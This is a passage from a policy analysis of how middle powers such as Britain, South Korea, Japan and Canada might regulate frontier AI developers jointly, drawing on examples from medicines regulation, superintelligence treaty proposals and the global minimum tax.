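Britain gave up its vote on EU rules when it left the bloc, and it lacks the EU's power to shape markets, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes. It could copy the AI Act's duties, but the EU would decide how those duties changed, so Britain would depend on others for its rules as well as its technology. The Commission also has no obligation to give AISI what it learns from a developer, and much of that information would be confidential.

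Britain could also pool its rules with other countries outside the EU, using medicines as a model. Drug companies often apply late to sell new products in smaller markets, so the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland began sharing the work of assessing them. Britain joined their group, the Access Consortium, in 2021. A company can submit one application, the regulators divide up the review, and each country still makes its own decision. A similar arrangement for frontier models would address Jonathan Reynolds's worry about losing access, because developers could enter several markets with one set of tests. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada already have government institutes that study AI safety and have taken part in joint testing exercises.

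The countries would first have to agree which models to test. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found that under all of them developers are expected to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce a model's risks. It found much less agreement on which models and harms to cover. A group including South Korea and the EU would have to choose between thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Japan would need to accept penalties, or at least let the others impose them.

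More countries may soon be willing to regulate frontier developers. In November 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that Australia was preparing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports. Australia also wants data centres, so its plans are further evidence that countries competing for investment can regulate.

### Proposals for middle powers to act together

The most ambitious recent proposal is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues. It proposes a treaty under which middle powers would agree not to build superintelligence, monitor one another, and restrict trade with countries that refused to join. Each new member would make the restrictions more costly to outsiders, until even the United States and China had reason to sign. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, founded ControlAI, the group behind the first "kill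 switch" amendment in the Commons.

The early members would take most of the risk. Britain and Canada rely on American chips and models, and Washington showed in June that it can cut off foreign access within a day. If only a handful of countries imposed trade restrictions on the United States, they would probably suffer more than it would. The plan might work if a large group joined at the start, but that is when countries would be hardest to persuade.

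*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, proposed that middle powers instead combine their money, researchers and computing power to build frontier models together. At Davos in January 2026, Carney said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies. A shared developer would give its owners a secure supply of AI and could let them all inspect it. But every member would also have the conflict of interest that France had over Mistral, unless they put an independent body in charge of safety.

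Burnham's Manchester Compact is broader than either because it would include the United States and China, but it would require less. A group of middle powers could start with something in between, such as a common form for the incident reports that developers must already send to California and the EU, and add compulsory testing once the group was large enough.

International tax policy shows that such cooperation is possible, but that American pressure may limit it. Countries long competed for multinational companies by cutting corporate taxes, and in 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15%. If a company's home country taxed it less, other members could collect the difference, so moving its headquarters would not help it avoid the minimum. South Korea was the first to pass the rules, and Britain, Japan, Canada and France followed. In 2025 American legislators proposed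 a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7 responded by agreeing to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main rules.

The members had solved the problem of competing with one another but gave way to a larger power. Almost all the frontier developers that Britain wants to regulate are American. A joint AI rule would probably survive a company's threat to build elsewhere, but a threat of tariffs would endanger it much more.

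### The limits of four cases

Four countries are too few to measure how much competition for investment weakens regulation. They differ in language, political system, trade and attitude to official guidance, and any of these could explain why South Korea has penalties and Japan does not. France did not choose its frontier rules independently, so its case is evidence more about pooled regulation than about what a middle power does alone. A selection with Australia or Brazil in place of Japan might look more favourable to regulation, and one with Singapore or the United Arab Emirates less favourable.

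All four governments may also have softened their plans because they worried about Washington's reaction. If so, their cases are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

South Korea matters more than the other three because one example is enough to disprove the claim that a middle power cannot regulate frontier developers. But nobody knows what law South Korea would have passed if it had not wanted investment. Its fine of 30 million won could reflect fear of losing developers, haste by a parliament in crisis, or a ministry's ordinary caution when regulating a technology for the first time.
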